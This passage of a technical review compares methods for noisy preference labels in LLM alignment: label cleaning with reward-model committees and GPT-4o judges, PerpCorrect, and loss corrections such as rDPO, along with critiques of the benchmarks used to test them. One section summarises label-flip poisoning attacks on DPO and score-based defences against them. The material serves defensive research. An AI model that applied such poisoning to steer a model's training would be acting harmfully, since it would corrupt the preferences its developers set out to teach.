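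Exact influence is slow to compute for language models. For these 5,000 pairs and a model with one billion parameters, it took ten hours on a high-end graphics processor. The group therefore tried a substitute called LossDiff, which measures how much lower each training pair's loss is under a helper model trained on the validation set than under the current model. Computing LossDiff and a second score, the implicit reward margin, took five minutes in total.

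A small training step on the validation set moves the parameters by −η∇L_val, where η is the step size. To first order, this lowers the loss on a training pair d by η∇L_valᵀ∇ℓ(d). Apart from the sign and the factor η, that is the influence formula without the Hessian, which is why LossDiff can substitute for influence. On one model, the correlation between the two was 0.77.

PerpCorrect's helper therefore works much like an influence function, since both treat a pair as suspicious when learning from the clean pairs makes its label less plausible. The Hessian may still matter for finding errors. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias left it out, their method was no better than random at picking out harmful pairs.

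Zhang and colleagues combined LossDiff with the implicit reward margin to select 50 to 64% of the training data. Models trained on the selection had win rates 13.6 points higher on average than models trained on all the data. The best selection differed from model to model, and some pairs helped one model but harmed another. Whether the annotator chose the better answer does not depend on which model trains on the pair, so a pair's influence does not establish whether its label is correct.

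## Cleaning data with reward models and language-model judges

PerpCorrect and the influence methods start from pairs that someone has checked or selected. A developer without such pairs can use other models to judge which answer is better, then remove or reverse the labels that disagree with those judgments. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 such cleaning methods on four public datasets. Its benchmark, PrefCleanBench, adds no artificial label flips, so it tests cleaning on the defects already in the data.

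### Eight ways to flag a pair

The simplest method uses GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, to score each answer from 1 to 10, and flags a pair if the rejected answer scores higher than the chosen one. Scoring the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic-HH, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, costs about $350.

Two kinds of method use reward models. The "reward gap" method trains eight of them on the dataset itself, averages the gap r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) across them, and flags the pairs with the lowest averages. Because these models are trained on the labels they are meant to check, they can confirm errors in those labels, just as a model in training can. The other kind uses a committee of six public reward models trained elsewhere. Each votes against a label if it scores the rejected answer higher. One version flags a pair only if all six vote against its label, and another flags it if at least four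 do.

The other four methods are rules of thumb about quality. Two use a tagging model to describe each prompt. One keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags, and the other keeps the 6,000 with the most varied tags. The remaining two methods measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the answer, using the perplexity ratio PPL(y|x)/PPL(y). If an answer has a perplexity of 10 by itself and 5 after the prompt, the ratio is 0.5. The first of these methods filters on the chosen answer's ratio, and the second filters on the difference between the two answers' ratios.

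Yeh and Li tried five of these eight methods with both removal and reversal and the other three with removal only, for a total of 13 combinations.

### How the benchmark scores a cleaned dataset

Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B on each version of a dataset, first to imitate the chosen answers and then with one pass of DPO. They compared the results by average reward and win-tie rate. The average reward is the mean score that URM, a reward model outside the committee, gives to the trained model's answers. The win-tie rate is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o scores the answer from the model trained on cleaned data at least as high as the answer from the model trained on the original data.

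The win-tie rate makes cleaning look better than it is, because it counts ties as wins. If two equally good models tie on 20% of prompts, each has a win-tie rate of 60%. Of the 52 cleaned-data models, 45 had a rate above 50%, but only 22 had a higher average reward than the uncleaned baseline. With 200 prompts, the rate also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Average reward is therefore more informative here, although its units have no natural meaning and Yeh and Li did not repeat the training runs.

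The table shows average rewards after DPO. Where there are two numbers, the first is for removing the flagged pairs and the second for reversing their labels.

| Flagging method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Reward gap | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
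| All six reward models | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| At least four of the six | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| Difference in prompt ratios | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |
| Chosen answer's prompt ratio | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Most varied tags | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

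Removing the pairs that most of the committee rejects gave the highest reward on all four datasets, with win-tie rates of 65 to 77%. It was the only method to beat the baseline on every dataset, and it kept most of its advantage when Yeh and Li changed the base model or the training algorithm.

The results for the two tag rules are a reason to interpret these gains cautiously. The rules use neither the answers nor the label, yet they raised the reward on three of the four datasets, and the "most tags" rule had the highest win-tie rate on two. On Anthropic-HH they kept 6,000 prompts from a dataset of 160,800 pairs. Perhaps those prompts are unusually good, or a much shorter training run suits this setup. A run on randomly chosen pairs would help distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark does not include one.

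### Removal against reversal

Removal led to a higher reward than reversal in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. Reversal led to a higher reward than leaving the data uncleaned in only three of 20.

Flipped labels alone cannot explain this. Suppose that training on a correct label is worth +1 and training on a wrong one −1, and that a share p of the flagged labels is wrong. Keeping the labels is then worth 1 − 2p per flagged pair, removing the pairs is worth 0, and reversing the labels is worth 2p − 1. Reversing is best if p is above one half and keeping is best if p is below one half, with removal second in both cases.

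Removing flagged pairs can be better than both keeping and reversing their labels only if some pairs do harm under either label. Suppose each correct label adds 1 to the data's value and each flipped label subtracts 1. Suppose also that 100 flagged pairs consist of 35 with flipped labels, 30 with correct ones, and 35 with two bad answers, each of which subtracts 1 under either label. Keeping every label then gives 30 − 35 − 35 = −40, reversing every label gives 35 − 30 − 35 = −30, and removing the pairs gives 0.

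Such pairs are common in Anthropic-HH. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, had people judge a sample again and sorted the unreliable pairs by cause. Where the new annotators agreed that both answers were bad, the main causes were harmful suggestions (39%) and false or irrelevant content (36%). Where they disagreed with one another, differing thresholds, criteria and tastes explained 94% of cases and plain mislabelling 2%. That 2% is not the share of mistakes in the whole dataset, because new annotators should mostly agree with one another when a label is plainly wrong, so such pairs would rarely appear in the low-agreement group.

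Yeh and Li found something similar when they read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so reversing them added errors. In this benchmark, reversing a label also changes the imitation stage, where the model learns to copy the answer now labelled as chosen.

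The largest contrast in the table, on PKU-SafeRLHF, is also the hardest to interpret. Removing the pairs that most of the committee rejected raised the reward from 6.32 to 8.48, and reversing their labels instead cut it to 3.18. But removing only the subset that all six models rejected also cut the reward, to 3.27. Two other reward models also scored these weak runs below the baseline, so the fault lies in the trained models and not in one evaluator. Yeh and Li do not explain the low scores. On the other three datasets, removal by majority vote beat reversal by 0.3, 0.2 and 1.4 points, which is a better guide to the usual difference.

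Reversing labels did help in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a large project that built a set of 40 million preference pairs from public sources and discarded about 14 million that failed checks by people, language models or reward models. Adding discarded pairs back with their labels reversed improved the project's reward models at every stage of an early trial. The checks drew on human-verified examples, so a larger share of the flagged labels may have been wrong. Reward models also learn to rank answers, not imitate them, so a pair of bad answers may do less damage. Liu and colleagues did not verify the reversed labels and warn that some may be noisy.

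### One judge or six

The case for a committee rests on independent errors. If each judge is right about 80% of pairs and 20% of the labels are flipped, the results are:

| Rule | Flipped labels caught | Correct labels flagged | Share of flagged labels that are flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| At least four of six | 90% | 2% | 93% |
| All six | 26% | 0.01% | 99.9% |

This also suggests why a majority vote might work better than a unanimous one, which misses most of the flipped labels. But if the real committee were this accurate and flips were the only defect, reversing the labels it flagged would have worked better than removing them.

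Real judges make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap in nine language models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges carry as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, φ was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/4.52 ≈ 2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 92.7% of pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%. At the same correlation, six judges would be equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, though Kohli did not test reward models of the kind in the committee.

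Finding the best single judge requires trusted labels, as Kohli points out. The practical advantage of a committee is that users who don't know which model is best don't have to rely on just one.

PrefCleanBench does not isolate the effect of committee size either, because its single judge, GPT-4o, is not one of the six reward models in the committee. The six score between 90% and 95% on RewardBench, and Liu and colleagues list GPT-4o at 87%. But GPT-4o does better on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, matching 68% of them, while the five committee members that Liu and colleagues list match 52% to 64%. The committee's lead in PrefCleanBench could come from its size, from the kind of judgement that reward models make, or from their similarity to the evaluator.

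Yeh and Li offer another explanation, based on reading pairs where GPT-4o and the committee disagreed. The two answers in these pairs were usually of similar quality. If both were harmful, they argue, GPT-4o had about an even chance of keeping the pair, while the committee's mixed votes made removal more likely. But if each of the six reward models voted independently and at random, at least four would vote against the label only 34% of the time, and a 3–3 split keeps the pair. The explanation works only if the reward models share a tendency to reject the chosen answer in such pairs.

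### How much to remove

The reward-gap and prompt-ratio rules need the share of pairs to flag to be set in advance, but the committee and GPT-4o methods do not. Yeh and Li tried shares of 10, 20, 30 and 40% and concluded that the best is between 20 and 30%, close to estimates of the noise rate in Anthropic-HH.

The reason for a middle value is that removal starts with the most suspicious pairs, but as it continues, a growing share of the pairs it discards are useful. The paper's results support this range only loosely. Across two rules and four datasets, removing 20 or 30% gave the best win-tie rate in five of eight cases and the best average reward in three, while removing 10% gave the best average reward in four.

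The best share of pairs to remove also need not equal the noise rate unless the detector is nearly perfect. Removing another pair helps only while that pair is more likely to do harm than good. In the earlier calculation for PerpCorrect, with 20% of labels flipped and poorly separated curves, the threshold flagged only 16% of pairs. If the data also contains many bad pairs with correct labels, the best share could be above the flip rate.

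For these rules, the main results use a share that Yeh and Li picked after seeing the scores. A developer doing the same would need a trustworthy evaluation, which again requires outside judgement.

### The clean labels behind the judges

None of these 13 methods requires the user to supply a clean validation set, but the judges still contain information from labels that other people collected and partly checked.

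Yeh and Li's committee of reward models is the clearest example of a cleaning method that depends on clean labels. They chose its members from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, and RewardBench's makers had filtered or verified many of the benchmark's pairs by hand. The selection therefore used a clean validation set that others had built. The reward models also learned from large preference datasets, many of whose labels were never verified, so the method depends on a large amount of ordinary preference data as well as a small amount of checked data.

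Checked labels also help developers build better judges. In one round of the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, filtering new data with language models alone improved the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering improved it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar examples that people had verified added 0.9 points to the language-model-only result. In a separate test, human checking brought a gain of 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 3.2 points when they followed detailed guidelines and could use search engines and other tools.

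Those upstream labels also contain errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) flags test items on which stronger models disagree with the official answer more often than weaker ones do. It flagged 13% of the items it analysed in RewardBench's ordinary chat section, 10% in hard chat and 4% in safety. Not every flagged item is wrong, but label errors can raise the leaderboard scores of models that share them. Skywork-Reward-V2's 8-billion-parameter model agreed with 78% of the flagged labels across several preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may overlap with the benchmarks or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. The model's record scores, and the gains that Liu and colleagues measured on the same kind of benchmark, therefore warrant some caution.

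Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from the training set shared by an earlier generation of its reward models because the pairs overlapped with RewardBench prompts. The committee includes a model trained on the corrected set.

Existing reward models are also informative only for a limited range of data. One trained on English chat, for example, provides little verified information about legal advice in Finnish. A developer working on Finnish legal advice may be able to run the committee, but would need labels from that domain to know whether its votes are accurate.

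### When judge and evaluator share errors

Suppose the committee and the evaluator both overrate long answers. The committee removes pairs in which a short answer won, so the trained model writes longer answers and the evaluator scores it higher, even if all the removed labels were correct.

The models in PrefCleanBench are related closely enough for this to be a concern. According to Liu and colleagues, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model or very similar training data. By their account, at least four of the six committee members are Skywork's own models or are derived from Skywork's models or data. The evaluator, URM, also started from a Skywork reward model, according to *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, the 2024 paper that introduced it. It was then trained on HelpSteer2, one of the four datasets that Yeh and Li cleaned.

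Similarly, GPT-4o both cleans the data and judges the win-tie rate, using the same prompt. This should favour its own cleaning, but its win-tie rates after removal were only 49% on Anthropic-HH and 47% on HelpSteer2.

Yeh and Li checked their results with two more reward models. With OffsetBias, which Liu and colleagues do not list among the models derived from Skywork, majority-vote removal came first on all four datasets. With the other, which is from the same family as a committee member, it came first on two datasets and slightly below the uncleaned baseline on UltraFeedback. Yeh and Li also report high agreement between GPT-4o's judgements and people's on 50 Anthropic-HH prompts, but do not give the figure. Together with GPT-4o's preference for the models trained on cleaned data, these checks make it unlikely that the whole gain is an artefact of URM, but they do not rule out a bias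 that most of these models share.

Yeh and Li also acknowledge that, without verified labels, the benchmark cannot measure the share of unreliable pairs that a method finds or the share of good pairs that it wrongly flags. A method could raise the reward by removing vague prompts while leaving most flipped labels in place, and the reward alone would not show which it had removed. They propose a benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels.

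### Newer judges

GPT-4o and the six reward models are old by late-2026 standards, and stronger judges should make fewer simple mistakes. But several 2026 studies of newer or improved judges still use human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot to another. It corrects the judges' errors with human votes on a random 10% of the comparisons, or about 40 to 50 votes for each pair of chatbots.

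A small labelled sample can also help extract information from a judge that its stated verdicts leave out. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) uses human preference labels to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, and leaves the judge unchanged. With the same number of human labels, the probe produced better preference labels than methods that only adjust the judge's verdicts. Models trained with DPO on the probe's labels were also more accurate on trusted test pairs than models trained with DPO on the verdicts. On a benchmark where the verdicts were less distorted, the gain was only 0.016, though it was larger when labels were scarce. The paper does not claim that the probe's labels are as good as human ones.

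Whether such labels can replace a dataset's original labels may depend on the training method. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a probe relabelled Anthropic's dialogue data, and four people compared the resulting models on 250 pairs of answers. With IPO, a variant of DPO, the model trained on the probe's labels won 76% of comparisons against one trained on 50,000 original labels. With DPO, the probe's labels did better than random labels but worse than the originals.

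## Direct comparisons of loss correction and data cleaning

Few studies test a corrected loss and a cleaning method on the same noisy preferences. Kong and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing PerpCorrect against cDPO and rDPO. PerpCorrect uses about 50 clean pairs to find and reverse wrong labels, whereas cDPO and rDPO keep the labels and adjust the loss for an assumed flip rate.

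### PerpCorrect against the corrected losses

Kong and colleagues flipped 10 to 40% of the training labels at random and measured reward accuracy on test pairs without added flips. In the table, PerpCorrect means plain DPO on the cleaned data.

| Dataset and model | Flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PerpCorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden HH, Llama-2-7B | 10% | 92.5% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| | 20% | 82.6% | 90.9% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
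| | 30% | 68.5% | 83.2% | 93.9% | 95.5% |
| | 40% | 53.2% | 65.6% | 90.5% | 94.9% |
| Golden HH, phi-2 | 10% | 93.2% | 97.2% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| | 40% | 55.0% | 66.7% | 84.6% | 96.4% |
| OASST1, phi-2 | 10% | 66.9% | 67.3% | 64.0% | 71.3% |
| | 40% | 52.4% | 49.2% | 45.2% | 68.5% |

On Golden HH with 10% of labels flipped, all three defences work and differ very little in accuracy. With Llama-2-7B, PerpCorrect beats rDPO by about six of the 654 test pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, its lead is 4.5 points for Llama-2-7B and 12 points for phi-2, although rDPO's accuracy with phi-2 had a standard deviation of almost eight points between runs.

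On OASST1, rDPO did worse than plain DPO at every noise level. With 40% of the labels flipped, the models trained with either corrected loss scored below 50%, so they had learned nothing useful about the ranking.

rDPO's advantage over DPO at 40% flips therefore ranges from +37 points on Golden HH to −7 on OASST1. On Anthropic's original dialogue data it was only +2, in the runs by Wu and colleagues. One likely reason is that rDPO needs the flips to cancel out across similar pairs. Most pairs in Golden HH teach the model the same contrast, between GPT-4's answers and weaker ones, while the pairs in the multilingual OASST1 have less in common.

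PerpCorrect's accuracy on OASST1 falls only from 71% to 68% as the share of flipped labels rises from 10% to 40%. This suggests that the result depends mostly on the helper model rather than on the original labels. The helper was already trained with DPO on clean pairs, so it may rank the test pairs well by itself. Kong and colleagues don't report the helper's accuracy or include a model trained only on the 50 clean pairs. Without those two baselines, it is hard to tell how much the cleaned dataset adds.

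They also don't report the flip rates they used for cDPO and rDPO. They say these methods estimate the rate by cross-validation on clean data. The rates can't have been zero, TRL's default, because the results differ from DPO's. But if the rates were badly chosen, loss correction could do better than the table shows. There is also no run without added flips, which would show whether PerpCorrect damages data that needs no cleaning.

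### Reward models and combined defences

Kong and colleagues repeated the Golden HH experiment with reward models. The accuracies below are those of the reward models themselves.

| Flips | Standard loss | Conservative loss | Robust loss | PerpCorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.6% | 96.2% | 95.9% | 96.4% |
| 20% | 92.7% | 93.6% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 90.2% | 90.6% | 92.1% | 94.0% |
| 40% | 86.3% | 88.0% | 90.6% | 93.2% |

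Flipped labels do much less damage here. With 40% of labels flipped, the undefended reward model still reached 86%, compared with 53% for DPO, so any defence had less room to improve the result. PerpCorrect beat the robust loss by 2.6 points, which is less than the robust loss's standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs.

The two kinds of defence can also work together. After cleaning the data, Kong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with five losses. For cDPO and rDPO, they set the flip rate to PerpCorrect's estimate of the remaining errors.

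| Loss | 10% flips, uncleaned | 10% flips, cleaned | 40% flips, uncleaned | 40% flips, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.5% | 97.5% | 53.2% | 94.9% |
| SLiC | 96.7% | 97.0% | 58.6% | 94.6% |
| IPO | 98.1% | 98.7% | 61.6% | 97.6% |
| cDPO | 96.0% | 98.1% | 65.6% | 88.4% |
| rDPO | 96.7% | 96.0% | 90.5% | 95.7% |

Cleaning the data before rDPO lowered accuracy by 0.7 points when 10% of labels were flipped and raised it by 5.3 points when 40% were. Accuracy rose at only two of the four noise levels, although Kong and colleagues describe a modest improvement at almost all of them. On cleaned data, rDPO was slightly worse than plain DPO at noise levels up to 30% and slightly better at 40%, so most of the benefit comes from the cleaning.

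That is roughly what one would expect, because there is little left for rDPO to correct. The remaining errors are the labels the helper misjudged, so they are no longer random. They probably cluster in certain kinds of pair, so a single flip rate describes them poorly.

The base loss also affects the results. With 10% of labels flipped, IPO without any defence reached 98.1%, more than either rDPO or PerpCorrect followed by DPO. If a comparison changes both the base loss and the defence, readers could easily attribute a gain to the wrong one.

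### Cleaning real data for eight training algorithms

In PrefCleanBench, which adds no label flips, Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO and seven other algorithms, including rDPO. The table shows the average reward for uncleaned data and for two of the cleaning rules: removal by the committee's majority vote, and the "most tags" rule, which ignores the answers and labels.

| Training and cleaning | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
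|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, uncleaned | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| DPO, majority vote | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| rDPO, uncleaned | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
| rDPO, majority vote | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |
| rDPO, most tags | 4.95 | 3.82 | 5.95 | 6.30 |

On uncleaned data, rDPO scored below DPO on all four datasets. Even when trained on data cleaned by majority vote, it scored below DPO trained on uncleaned data. The benchmark doesn't establish that loss correction works badly in general. Its appendix lists the learning rate, batch size and β for the preference training, but no flip rate for rDPO. If the rate was zero, the two losses were identical and the gaps come from random variation between runs. If it was too high, rDPO would have pushed the model to extremes on pairs where people disagree. rDPO also produces larger gradients than DPO, so a learning rate that suits DPO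 may be too high for it.

Liang and colleagues found further evidence that rDPO does harm when few labels are flipped. They compared it with DPO on three datasets and two 7-billion-parameter models. rDPO's win rate was 0.6 to 3.6 points lower than DPO's in all six cases without added flips, but 0.5 to 10.8 points higher in all six with 40% flips. ROPO beat both methods throughout, but it also trains on newly written answers, so this was not a test of filtering alone.

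In PrefCleanBench, majority-vote cleaning raised the average reward in 30 of the 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. The "most tags" rule raised it in 25, even though it can't detect flipped labels, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from dealing with wrong labels.

The gains from cleaning under the two losses add to that doubt. Majority-vote cleaning added 1.29, 0.14, 2.16 and 0.33 to DPO's reward on the four datasets, and 1.15, 0.13, 1.14 and 0.34 to rDPO's. If rDPO had already dealt with the defects that the committee removes, cleaning should have helped it much less than DPO, but on three datasets it helped both almost equally. Either rDPO was badly tuned, or most of what the committee removed was something other than flipped labels, such as pairs of bad answers.

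Yeh and Li suggest that noise-tolerant loss functions benefit more from selecting good prompts than from removing bad labels. The results for rDPO are too close to establish a pattern. The tag rule had the higher win-tie rate on three datasets, but each rule had the higher average reward on two.

### A simulation with equal clean data

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, come closest to giving every method the same help. In their simulation, a vector of features describes each pair, and the true margin is a weighted sum of those features. They tuned all methods on the same clean validation data and measured how well each method recovered the true weights.

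The paper's own method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a weight for how reliable its label is. A pair counts as it does in DPO if its weight is 1, has no influence if it is one half, and has its label reversed if it is 0. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label.

The relative error in the table depends on both the length and the direction of the estimated weight vector. The angle error depends only on the direction, and the direction alone determines which answer ranks higher.

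| Method | Relative error, random flips | Angle error, random flips | Angle error, feature-dependent flips | Angle error, flips on clear-cut pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on correct labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.078 |
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.591 | 0.150 |
| rDPO | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.592 | 0.147 |
| Likelihood that allows for flips | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.571 | 0.093 |
| Discarding suspicious pairs | 0.410 | 0.383 | 0.576 | 0.095 |
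| PLC-DPO | 0.394 | 0.377 | 0.577 | 0.111 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.566 | 0.092 |

With random flips, rDPO and discarding suspicious pairs perform almost equally well, cutting DPO's relative error by about a third and leaving its angle error unchanged. They restore the strength of the preferences without improving the ranking, which fits the earlier result that symmetric flips weaken preferences but don't reverse them. This doesn't explain the large differences in reward accuracy on Golden HH, which probably arose because the language model memorised flipped labels under plain DPO, something a simple linear model can hardly do.

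When label flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference, no method does well. The best one closes only about 6% of the gap in angle error between DPO and training on correct labels, even though it was tuned on clean data.

Discarding pairs clearly beats rDPO in the last column, where the flips fall only on pairs with a true preference of 97% or more. These flips are easy to detect, and discarding removed 94% of them but only 0.4% of the correct labels. The likelihood that allows for flips does equally well without removing anything. This loss correction has the same form as UDPO and gives little influence to labels that the model strongly contradicts. Performance here depends on whether a method limits the influence of extreme errors, which methods in both families can do.

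Luo and colleagues also measured how much correction increases error when no labels are flipped. The relative error was 0.162 for DPO, 0.178 for RW-DPO and 0.445 for rDPO.

### Better win rates without better detection

The same researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, this time giving cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. They compared each model with one trained by DPO on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means that the method fully made up for the added noise.

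| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Even with the correct flip rate, rDPO recovered only part of the performance lost to the added label flips. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, which evaluate each preference pair during training, beat the model trained on unflipped labels, so repairing the added flips can't fully explain their performance.

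Luo and colleagues checked which pairs the two methods had corrected. With 30% of the labels flipped, 30% of PLC-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs, the same share as if it had been spread at random. For RW-DPO the share was 51%, yet the two methods had almost the same win rate. So a method can improve its win rate without finding the wrong labels, perhaps because any softening of the labels limits overfitting.

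This also complicates Cho and colleagues' argument for reversing labels, which is that discarding suspicious pairs wastes information that a reversed label could provide. In their ablation, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 59.0%, compared with 53.4% for a version that only gave uncertain pairs less weight. If the reversals land on pairs more or less at random, the gain must have some other source. But they did find better-than-chance detection in their own tests with random flips, so it is still unclear whether accurate reversals explain the gain.

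### Removing pairs that an attacker could exploit

An attacker who wants to steer a model can choose which labels to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes defences that need no clean labels, only an upper limit K on the number of flips. They score each pair by β times the distance between the feature vectors of its two answers, which measures how far a flip would shift the gradient. Swapping the answers doesn't change this distance, so an attacker can't lower a pair's score by flipping its label. One defence removes the K pairs with the highest scores, and a softer one keeps them but gives them less weight.

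In the experiments, removal helped most when the flipped labels were concentrated on high-scoring pairs, while lowering weights gave a smoother compromise between robustness and keeping useful data. Neither defence tries to identify which labels are wrong, so removal also discards correct labels on influential pairs.

Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attack can shift the gradient after removal. For undefended DPO, the worst possible shift is the sum of the K highest scores divided by the number of pairs. The version of the limit that depends only on the scores is always larger than this, so removal is not guaranteed to beat doing nothing. Removal helps if the removed pairs would have pulled the model in much the same direction as the others.

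### Five differences between the families

| | Loss correction with a fixed flip rate | Cleaning before training |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the noise | Usually the same flip rate for every pair | Wrong or harmful pairs differ detectably from good ones |
| Undoing a mistake | Change the rate and train again | Restore the original pairs and train again |
| Computing cost | One training run per candidate rate | Detection, then one training run |
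| Combination | Works on cleaned data, but needs a new flip rate | Works with any later loss |
| Clean data | None if the user guesses the rate; otherwise a sample to estimate or tune it | From none to thousands of pairs, sometimes through an existing judge |

The two families also treat disagreement between people differently. Suppose people split 90 to 10 in favour of answer A and 20% of labels flip. Of every 100 labels, 26 then favour B, of which 18 are flips and 8 are genuine minority votes. Even given the true split, a cleaning method couldn't separate the flips from the genuine votes. If it reversed all 26, it would be wrong 31% of the time, and every label would favour A. Given the correct flip rate, rDPO recovers the 90-to-10 split because it doesn't need to identify which labels are wrong.

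Luo and colleagues prove a general form of this limit. If a label is equally likely to be flipped or correct, and the true margin d is known, the best possible test of whether it was flipped errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), or 10% for a 90-to-10 preference split. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce this error for any individual label, but collecting repeated labels for the same pair could.

Mistakes are easier to find after cleaning than after rDPO, because someone can read the pairs that cleaning removed or reversed, and rDPO provides no such list. But cleaning can be undone only if someone kept the original data, and neither approach can repair a finished model without further training.

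Loss correction takes longer than it appears to when the flip rate has to be tuned. PerpCorrect doubled Kong and colleagues' total time from 12 hours to 24, but trying four flip rates for rDPO would take 48. In PrefCleanBench, the committee needed up to six hours on four high-end processors to score Anthropic-HH, while a preference training run took less than one and a half. However, the cleaned data can be reused for many runs, whereas a flip rate tuned for one model and learning rate may not suit another.

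### What a fair test would hold equal

Random flips make most of these defences look better than they would on real data. They leave most labels correct in every kind of pair, so a model can learn the right pattern from the noisy data and then identify the flipped labels. They also fit the assumptions of a single flip rate in rDPO and mirror-image curves in PerpCorrect, which content-dependent noise would not. Experiments with added flips treat the original labels as correct, so repairing a real error in the dataset does not improve a method's score.

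Most importantly, both methods should receive the same clean labels. PerpCorrect can train on 50 clean pairs, while rDPO can only use them to choose one number. A fair test would therefore include a model trained on the clean pairs alone and another trained on the noisy data and then on the clean pairs. If either matched PerpCorrect, its advantage over rDPO would come from the clean labels rather than the cleaning procedure.

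The methods should also have the same total computing budget, including any search for a flip rate, and each loss needs its own learning rate. For methods that remove data, training on a random subset of the same size would separate the effect of cleaning from the effect of shorter training. For methods that reverse labels, the equivalent control would be to reverse labels at random.

None of the published comparisons meets all these conditions. Luo and colleagues' simulation meets the most important one, equal clean data, but it uses a linear model, and its discarding method removes data during fitting rather than beforehand. No equally controlled test has compared rDPO with a separate cleaning step on a language model.

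## What clean labels reveal that noisy labels cannot

PerpCorrect uses clean labels to train its helper, while rDPO uses them to set its flip rate, although researchers often describe both methods as needing "a clean validation set". Developers can use such a set to measure the flip rate, choose settings and stopping points, train a detector of wrong labels, or adjust sample weights during training.

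A detector or a weighting scheme learns from the clean pairs what a correct label looks like. The need for clean labels is less obvious when estimating the flip rate or comparing models, since a developer with 100,000 noisy labels might hope to estimate the rate from those labels and hold some back for the comparison. Using the same clean pairs for more than one job is also a problem. A detector trained on 50 pairs will fit them well whatever its settings, so those pairs are a poor guide to which settings are best.

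### Error and disagreement can look the same

If a share η of correct labels favours answer A and the flip rate is ε, the recorded share for A is q = (1 − 2ε)η + ε. Very different situations can lead to the same recorded share:

| True preference for A (η) | Flip rate (ε) | Recorded share for A (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |

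In the top row, everyone prefers A, and annotators get a quarter of the labels wrong. In the bottom row, nobody makes a mistake, and 26% of people prefer B. Most datasets have one label per pair, so a model has to estimate q by pooling similar pairs. More data makes that estimate more precise but does not help distinguish the two rows.

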